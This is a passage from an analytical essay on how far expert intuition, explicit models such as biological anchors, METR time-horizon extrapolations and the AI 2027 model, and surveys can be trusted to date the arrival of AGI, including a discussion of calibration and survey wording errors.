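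Without reliable cues, experience doesn't help. Kahneman and Klein say this applies to long-term political forecasting, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Misleading feedback is worse than none. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and each new case would have made him more confident in his hunches.

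### Why confidence is a poor sign of accuracy

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and watched them in field tests. He felt sure he knew the candidates and how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

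According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together and much less on how good it is. Ten articles that predict AGI by 2030 are consistent with each other, even if nine of them repeat the tenth. An intuition that comes from skill also feels the same as one that comes from a mental shortcut, so people can't tell which they have from the feeling alone.

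One such shortcut is to answer an easier question. Kahneman and Klein describe a student, Julie, who could read fluently at four, and ask readers to guess her grades at the end of university. Most people immediately think of grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Similarly, someone who has just watched a new AI model write a working program may judge when AI will be able to do nearly every job by how impressive the program was.

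Numbers that people have just heard also influence their estimates. If researchers first ask whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people give much higher estimates of the average price than if the first question mentions $30,000. Kahneman and Klein would expect a difference of about $35,000. People whose answers have shifted confidently deny that the first number affected them. Forecasters who have read that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years may find it just as hard to tell how much that figure has influenced their own forecasts.

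### The argument for expert hunches

A supporter of expert hunches could use Kahneman and Klein's conditions to defend researchers' dates for AGI.

1. Intuition is reliable where feedback has trained it.
2. AI researchers get such feedback.
3. The date of AGI depends on the regularities they have learned.
4. So their hunches about the date of AGI are reliable.

The nurses and chess masters support the premise about trained intuition, provided that the feedback is accurate and there are regularities to learn.

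AI researchers plausibly also get suitable feedback on part of their work. Someone who changes how a small model learns may find out within days whether the change helped, and can try many changes in a year. Kahneman and Klein didn't study AI researchers, but this kind of work seems closer to nursing than to picking stocks. Not everyone who publishes on AI gets this feedback, since many researchers rarely train large models. The feedback can also mislead. A team that expects its next model to be more capable in general may train it heavily on programming and then test it mostly on programming. The high scores will seem to confirm the team's hunch, as the typhoid cases did for the physician.

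The weakest premise is that AGI's date depends on what researchers have learned. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so nobody has practice recognizing what comes just before it. The date also depends on chip supply, investors and governments, and researchers learn little about these from laboratory experiments. Even some of the technical causes are new. Alexander calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knows how fast research would go if AI supplied far more talent than there was computing power for it to use.

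Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones. The confidence they have earned in short-term judgement can then carry over to long-term judgement.

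Defenders of expert hunches can reply that earlier models will do more and more intellectual work before AGI can do nearly all of it, and that researchers see how each model turns out. If the same causes drive the nearer capabilities and AGI, skill in forecasting the next model should help in forecasting AGI, just as someone who has timed a train between the last ten stations can roughly estimate when it will reach the terminus.

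Two forecasts of AI progress can be hard to tell apart after six months even if they differ by more than a year on a later milestone. In May 2026, the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time was about three hours of software work. Suppose one researcher expects that length to double every four months and another expects it to double every six. For six months later, the first would forecast about 8.5 hours and the second 6, a difference small enough that one imprecise measurement might not show who was right. The length must double about 9.4 times to reach 2,000 hours, or about a year of human work, which would take just over three years at the faster rate and just under five at the slower one.

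Researchers could learn over several releases which rate was closer, so their experience would help with this part of the forecast. But the two researchers differ by only about a year and a half, while Hassabis and the median LEAP expert differ by more than twenty years. Most of the larger gap must come from other questions, such as whether the trend will last and whether an AI that can do a year of programming could also replace a lawyer or a manager at a reasonable cost. Forecasting the next model's programming scores gives little practice with those questions. Researchers could get some practice by predicting, before each release, how far the gains in programming will extend to other work.

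The reply therefore justifies some trust in researchers' hunches about the next year or two, and less with each year beyond that. Their dates for AGI may still be better than a layperson's, because researchers know facts that rule out some possibilities. But Tetlock's experts were also well informed, so knowledge alone doesn't guarantee an advantage over long periods.

### Four people with hunches

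An engineer at an AI company has a hunch that the next model will do worse on long tasks than its early test scores suggest. She has watched many models train, and she will know within weeks whether she was right. Her hunch probably meets both conditions for counting as evidence, so her colleagues should take it seriously even if she can't explain it. They should be more careful if the new model uses an unfamiliar training method. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged, so the patterns they have learned no longer apply.

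Suppose next that an economist thinks half of all firms will use AI agents by 2035. Surveys of firms give her regular feedback on forecasts for the coming year, and she may well have a feel for how quickly a product spreads once businesses start buying it. But only a few technologies in her lifetime have spread through the whole economy, and each took many years, so she can't have had much practice with ten-year forecasts. She knows about electricity and computers mainly from reading, so she should be able to write down the comparison she is relying on and let others check it.

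The head of an AI company says that AGI is three years away. He may have decades of practice choosing research projects, so his hunch about what his company can build next year could be excellent. But his date for AGI goes beyond anything he has had feedback on, and past success may make him overconfident about it. Kahneman and Klein note that business books celebrate leaders who trusted their gut feelings, although many of those successes owed more to luck than to intuition. His incentives are a separate reason for caution, even if his intuition is good.

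In the last case, one of the intensive-care nurses might expect AI to be running most hospitals by 2040. She has no experience of forecasting technology, and she will find out whether she was right too late to learn anything useful from it. Her hunch is very weak evidence, and her skill with sick babies doesn't make it stronger. She might still have a good sense of which new equipment her colleagues will refuse to use, since she has seen them accept some devices and abandon others.

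### Agreement without feedback

Nobody has had any feedback on some questions about AI, such as whether an AI system has subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when such a system would exist. Some respondents named the years by which they gave it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The median years in both groups were 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, the median was 2100 among the researchers and 2075 among the public.

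Agreement between two people is good evidence when each has some ability to find the answer and they reach it separately. If two doctors independently examine a patient and suspect the same rare illness, their agreement makes the diagnosis more credible. But the doctors have learned from earlier patients what the illness looks like. Respondents had no comparable cases to learn from, because nobody has ever confirmed that an AI system had subjective experience. They also weren't sure that anyone could, and the median answer in both groups was a 60% chance that people would be able to tell if such a system existed.

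There are simpler explanations for the match. The years 2030, 2050 and 2100 are round numbers, which people tend to choose when they have no precise view. Respondents who had to name years also could not answer "never". But on a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 25%. Both groups were also good at estimating their own group's answer in this format. That may mean 2050 is the conventional answer to this kind of question, though people may just have assumed that others agreed with them.

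Other respondents gave probabilities for set dates. The researchers' medians were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the public's were 30% and 60%. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in the 2070s for both groups, two decades later than 2050. This is only a rough estimate. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats, or between researchers and the public. So the two groups' forecasts are similar in either format, though the particular year might depend on which format is used.

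The medians match, but respondents within each group also disagreed widely. Among those who gave probabilities, the researchers' average for 2100 was 61%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. On average, both groups were only about 50% confident in their forecasts.

When pollsters asked Americans about machines' abilities in 2018, by contrast, the public gave far earlier dates than researchers did. Different definitions may explain part of that gap, and so may the researchers' technical knowledge. But the two groups gave similar answers about subjective experience, which would be surprising if technical knowledge were a good guide to it. More likely, that knowledge helped researchers little, and they had to rely on the same general impressions as the public.

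## Explicit models and the judgement inside them

A forecaster who has had no chance to train her intuition can write her reasoning down as an explicit model instead. She might assume that AI will be able to do year-long projects once its time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, and that the horizon doubles every four months. A critic who thinks six months is more realistic can change that number and recompute the date.

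Modellers call this kind of test sensitivity analysis. It shows which inputs affect the date most, and so which ones are worth debating or measuring better. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published model or build their own version. For instance, a METR researcher published a simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test influential AI models as rigorously as climate and macroeconomic models, and to compare the models' predictions with what happens.

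Somebody still has to choose a model's inputs, and there is no data for some of them. If the most important input is a hunch, the resulting date is mostly a hunch too, even if the model gives it to the nearest month.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, using biology to estimate how much computation the training would take.

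She began with an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations per second. A person has lived for about a billion (10^9) seconds by age 32, so a lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. This total was one of her six "anchors". Another was the computation done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 calculations. A third used the size of the human genome. The other three combined brain size with trends in machine learning, and differed in how long a model has to work before its success can be measured.

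Cotra gave each anchor a weight, which produced a spread of possible training requirements. She then lowered the requirements year by year to allow for better algorithms, and compared them with forecasts of chip prices and of how much a developer would spend. The result was about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

That date depends on Cotra's own judgement as well as on biology, because she chose how much weight to give each anchor. She gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 10% to evolution and 65% to the three machine-learning anchors. The raw figures for a lifetime and for evolution differ by a factor of 10^17, or about 56 doublings. If the computation a developer could afford doubled every year, choosing one of these two anchors over the other would move the date by about 56 years.

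Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, criticised the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, arguing that such estimates were hunches presented as calculations. He wrote that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost no guide to the other. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a brain-based calculation to predict human-level AI around 2010. Yudkowsky also pointed to an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away, which is roughly where Cotra had put it.

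Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the model mainly for its bounds on the date, not its median. Bounds depend less on the biology, since someone can doubt that training will take anything like 10^41 calculations and still think it unlikely to take more. Anyone confident that transformative AI is centuries away has to explain why even that much computation wouldn't be enough, or why nobody will ever be able to afford it. The lower bound is weaker, because a good enough algorithm might learn with far less computation than a human lifetime involves, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to it.

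In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she was now forecasting a less demanding milestone, an AI that could automate AI research. Choosing that milestone was a judgement that facts about the brain could not settle.

### From 16 hours to a work-year

Extrapolating METR's time horizon needs no biological estimates and far fewer inputs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

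Time horizons have since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on METR's January 2026 data, puts the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. By May 2026 the longest 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, so reaching it takes log₂(125), or 7.0, doublings. AI models reach a work-year in 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and in 49 months if each takes seven. Requiring three work-years instead of one adds log₂(3), or 1.6, doublings. The table also includes a doubling time of 89 days, which METR measured for the period since 2024.

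| Required task length | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 60 months |

The arithmetic is easy to check, but the required task length is a judgement. No AI has yet automated a whole research field or replaced a whole profession, so nobody has seen what time horizon that takes. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thought that even a model which could do month-long tasks 80% of the time would probably be some way from fully automating AI research. Somebody who disagreed could use the top row of the table and get a date more than a year earlier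 than the one in the middle row.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so all seven doublings lie beyond what it can reliably measure. Even shorter horizons are imprecise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months if each doubling takes four months. Better tests had not solved the problem by November, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

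The doubling time has held up better, though it also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its pool of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which alone would bring a work-year horizon five months closer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous outsider ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would distort the trend.

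Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the extrapolation assumes. It is unknown whether this pattern continues between 16 and 2,000 hours.

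The forecast in the LessWrong post on METR's data still depends on judgement. Its author finds growth of ten times a year but expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. That may well be right, but the median of about three years to AGI depends on how much slowing the author assumes, and another reader of the same chart could assume more or none.

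### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's chart covers software tasks, usually at a 50% success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that this is a low bar for work that has to be reliable, and that a 16-hour horizon in programming doesn't mean a model can do most things people do in 16 hours. METR partly answers the point about reliability by saying that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. It expects the same of higher success rates, though it would need many more tasks to measure them. But the 80% horizon in May was only about three hours, so reaching a given horizon at 80% would take 2.4 more doublings than at 50%, or nearly ten more months if each doubling takes four months.

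In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam calculates from figures Google and OpenAI published for their own work that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, a forecaster who started from real work would add 20 months to the forecast. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed number of doublings would not be enough.

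The gap looks smaller at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. So by October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, which suggests that the length they could handle at these success rates had more than doubled in seven months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. On programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, he finds them about 20 times longer, rather than the four times he had expected.

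These figures show that the time horizon can differ by a factor of hundreds depending on the work. They come from people using different success rates and ways of estimating task length, so they aren't evidence that Naam or Greenblatt has made a mistake. The work relevant to AGI includes law, management and teaching, where results are often hard to check, and METR's chart includes no tasks from these fields. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that little could be inferred about AGI from the trend, except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. Karnofsky defended biological anchors in a similar way, as a model that rules out some dates and leaves the rest open.

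### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project accounts for the effect of AI on AI research, which a plain extrapolation leaves out. In April 2025 its members published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, together with a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version of the model started from METR's horizon, assumed how long a horizon AI would need and how fast the horizon would grow, and then sped up the growth as AI took over more of the research. The modellers ran it many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges they had chosen, and the forecast was the spread of dates across the runs.

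In many of those runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The modellers argued that the step from one-year to two-year tasks should need less new skill than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. People who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one.

That assumption greatly changes the calculation. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months. AI models then reach a work-year in 21 months instead of 28, and three work-years in 24 instead of 34. But 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total stays below 40 months however many doublings are needed. Even if the required horizon were a million years, AI models would reach it within 40 months. They would also reach a work-year within 40 months if they could manage only one-second tasks today.

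The blogger titotal made this behaviour a central complaint in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. He argued that the curve had little theoretical or empirical support, fitted the historical data poorly, and largely determined the model's answer regardless of the measured horizon. He also found errors in the code and in how the project had presented the model. Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, acknowledged and corrected some of the errors but still defended accelerating growth as a reasonable possibility, given the argument about longer tasks.

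Publishing the model allowed a stranger to find mistakes that the modellers had missed, which he couldn't have done if they had offered only a hunch. But the main disagreement was over whether doublings get easier, and re-running the code could not resolve it because there was hardly any data for that input.

In August 2025 GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In the discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter pointed out that *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model in 2025 would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. The curve was too early, but only by months, since METR's figure for the Mythos preview the following May was just over three hours, more than seven times GPT-5's horizon.

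### Later revisions

The AI Futures Project replaced the model on 31 December 2025. The new version tracks "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model then simulates AI acquiring research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

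By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He did this partly by cutting the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. By the arithmetic above, this removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each, which could be a third or more of the whole revision. He may have had good reasons, such as watching how much programmers could already hand over to AI, but he was revising an input that nobody can measure yet.

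In August the AI Futures Project said that its dates had moved only slightly earlier and that it felt "somewhat more confident", because both the model and the evidence had improved. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance to a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

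The forecast changed sharply less than three months later. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development, whereas Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

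They checked the new date with several simpler models as well as their own.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
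| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All five dates fall within about a year and a half of each other. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods extrapolate from the same recent acceleration and several rely on figures from Anthropic. If that acceleration is temporary, all five dates will be too early.

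The filtered model needs particular care because Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and fewer than 4% of runs using Kokotajlo's August inputs had a speed-up that large. The remaining runs therefore rely on combinations of inputs that he had recently considered very unlikely. Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were wrong. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match November's figure by accident and produce inaccurate forecasts afterwards. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but could not reach a strong conclusion.

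The 1.7 is also largely a judgement. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Applying the 80% share on a multiplicative scale turns the central estimate of 2 into 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the range into about 1.2 to 2.4. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public report, including much of what METR had found most convincing. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admits readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. She also reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the source of the speed-up. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the redacted evidence.

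In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) explains that turning a horizon into a research speed-up requires detailed records of how long people spend prompting AI, waiting for it and checking its work. METR's visit to Anthropic avoided some of the guesswork in that conversion by measuring the speed-up directly, but it relied on evidence that few people can see.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same findings more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, and worries that some are now overreacting. He gives no formula for his figure, so it is a hunch, though one that takes the models into account.

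### When a model constrains its author

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model gave very low odds to an outcome that METR then reported in November. When this near-term prediction appeared to fail, the forecasters changed their minds, and Lifland moved his median by about three years. A bare forecast of "around 2030" could not have been tested so soon.

A model constrains its author much less when she can adjust an unmeasured input after seeing the resulting date. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI will arrive in 2028. She first requires that an AI complete tasks three work-years long, which gives 2029, then decides that one work-year is enough, which gives 2028. She may be sincere at each step, but the final date only reflects her original belief. She could guard against this by writing down the required task length before running the calculation, and by publishing the dates that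 her critics' values would give. Readers can also check whether she has ever published a result she didn't want.

A model can rule out some views even when its inputs are disputed. Counting from May 2026, the table of time horizons gives dates from March 2027 to May 2031, depending on the required task length and the doubling time. The median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050. For AI to take until then to reach a time horizon of one work-year, the doubling time would have to rise to about 41 months, nearly six times METR's original figure, and few people expect that. An expert who stands by 2050 more probably doubts that the trend will last, or that it extends beyond programming. Both doubts are debatable, but METR's chart has no data on either.

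## Calibration of long-range hunches and the case for stating numbers

Suppose an expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The outcome can't show whether 50% was the right figure, even if she took it from an explicit model. It could only shift people's trust slightly from one forecaster to another. If one had said 80% and another 40%, for example, AGI's arrival by 2050 would favor the first, who gave it twice the probability.

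A short record is weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. An overconfident forecaster, whose "80%" events really happen 70% of the time, has a 38% chance of getting eight or more right and appearing well calibrated.

We can learn much more from a hundred forecasts. A calibrated forecaster should get about 80 right, with a standard error (the typical size of a deviation due to luck) of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. Getting only 60 right would be five standard errors too low, which nobody could reasonably blame on luck. The overconfident forecaster would typically get 70 right, which is two and a half standard errors too low and enough to raise suspicion.

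This arithmetic works only if the events are independent. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, but treats its sample size as 380 because there were only 380 questions. Thousands of AI researchers have forecast when HLMI will arrive, and its arrival will settle all their forecasts at once. Even separate questions about AI are closely related. If progress is faster than a forecaster expects, she will probably give most of them too low a probability, so 100 resolved questions about AI may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones.

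Calibration is even harder to test for rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation tens of thousands might be enough, but nobody has a record that long either. This is a serious problem for forecasts of human extinction, the paper's subject. It matters less for AGI dates, since most forecasters give AGI far more than a 1% chance in the coming decades.

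### From short questions to long ones

The obvious substitute for a long-range forecasting record is a short-range one. But people in the tournament made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, whereas the median LEAP expert's date for AGI is 24 years away, more than a hundred times as far.

A forecaster who has learned not to say 95% when she means 80% will probably be less overconfident about 2050 too. But over 76 days most things stay as they are, so she can do well by betting against change, and that could be a bad habit over 24 years. Her skill may also be specific to a subject. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, her record on elections would be no reason to believe her.

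A little direct evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over long periods, though not on every subject. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. AI has been changing quickly, so it would be much harder to forecast.

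Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy examined past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. He reports in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* that many forecasts were too vague to judge, that the information needed to check others was hard to find, and that forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.

When researchers can't wait for outcomes, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) suggest a partial substitute in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, which is to check whether a person gives similar answers to similar questions and different answers to different ones. AI researchers give very different dates for automating all tasks and automating all occupations, which is a warning sign on that test. Passing it would prove little, though, because someone can be consistently wrong.

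The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers and is the subject of *Improving judgments of existential risk*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. They argue that it depends on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they try harder, and on their having no easier way to predict each other. Once someone has published a median, forecasters can predict each other more easily by repeating it.

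### How the format changes the answer

A long-range forecast also depends on how the researcher asks for it. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave half of its respondents three probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half three periods and asked for probabilities.

| Question about HLMI | Median answers |
|---|---|
| In how many years will its chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
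| What is its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

Respondents asked for a year put even odds 20 years away, while those asked for a probability gave a 30% chance for the same period. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found that the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The widely quoted date of 2047 combines the two. The first format alone would have given 2040 and the second 2057, although both groups came from the same population of researchers and were surveyed in the same month.

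The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and on narrower questions. The median respondent asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 said 50%. Of those asked instead for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. However, the survey on subjective experience in AI systems found no significant difference between the formats.

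Nobody has established the cause. Anchoring, the pull of whatever number comes to mind first, could be part of it. Someone who has to name a year may start from today, count forwards and stop too soon. Someone who has to give a probability for a stated period may start from zero, because HLMI doesn't exist yet, and not move far enough up. If so, the first format gives dates that are too early and the second gives dates that are too late, but only the arrival of HLMI could show by how much.

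The first format also encourages people to give ranges that are too narrow. The median answers put 80% of the probability between 5 and 50 years away, but in the second format the median respondent gave HLMI only an even chance of arriving within 40 years. Friedman and colleagues describe overconfidence, the tendency to attach too much certainty to an estimate, as the most consequential bias for their subject. The AI Impacts respondents may have shown it when they named their 90% year. A forecaster can check for this bias by answering in both formats on different days.

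### What happens after people answer

Researchers make further choices when they combine the answers. AI Impacts fitted each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass through all three. In a 2024 analysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski found that some of the fits were very poor. One respondent put the chance within 150 years at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, or odds of several thousand to 1.

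Surprisingly, the dates in the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used flexible curves that matched every answer exactly. Poorly fitting curves therefore don't explain the survey's headline dates, although they are unreliable guides to what individual respondents think.

Taking the median of the curves instead of their average made a large difference. Experts' probabilities for full automation of labour by 2080 cluster near 0% and near 100%. In an invented example, 55 of 100 experts say 2% and the other 45 say 98%. The average is about 45% and the median is 2%. If six experts switch from 2% to 98%, the average rises only to 51%, but the median jumps to 98%. Adamczewski preferred the median mainly for convenience and had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

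The published chart of the 2023 results can also make researchers seem to agree more than they do. Its narrow band, marked as a 95% confidence interval, shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how uncertain researchers are or how much they disagree. When Adamczewski combined the questions on tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. A band covering 95% of respondents would have filled almost the whole chart.

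### The LEAP wording error

A survey question can produce misleading results even if every respondent has a clear opinion. LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had mixed up three questions.

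To see the difference, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she sees a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and she expects 85% of panelists to choose it. If it doesn't, she puts both figures at 20%. This example is adapted from titotal, with slightly simplified numbers.

| Question | Where it appeared | Her best answer |
|---|---|---|
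| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text of the report | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | Footnote | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself | 35% |

The last answer is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%, and it is best because the institute penalizes squared errors. If the institute penalized the absolute error instead, she should answer 20%, even though her beliefs would be the same.

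The error could also be large in the other direction. An expert who shared those views of the panel and calculated an answer of 23% to the survey's question would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. Probably few people did this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it. Some respondents may have given their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the panel's vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

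The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panel's collective judgement is more useful than that of one stubborn member who would call progress rapid whatever happened. He said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the other results.

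The institute's reasons justify asking a question it can score, but not leaving out the question readers care about. titotal suggests asking for both the expert's own probability and a prediction of the panel's vote, which would have required one more answer but avoided the problem.

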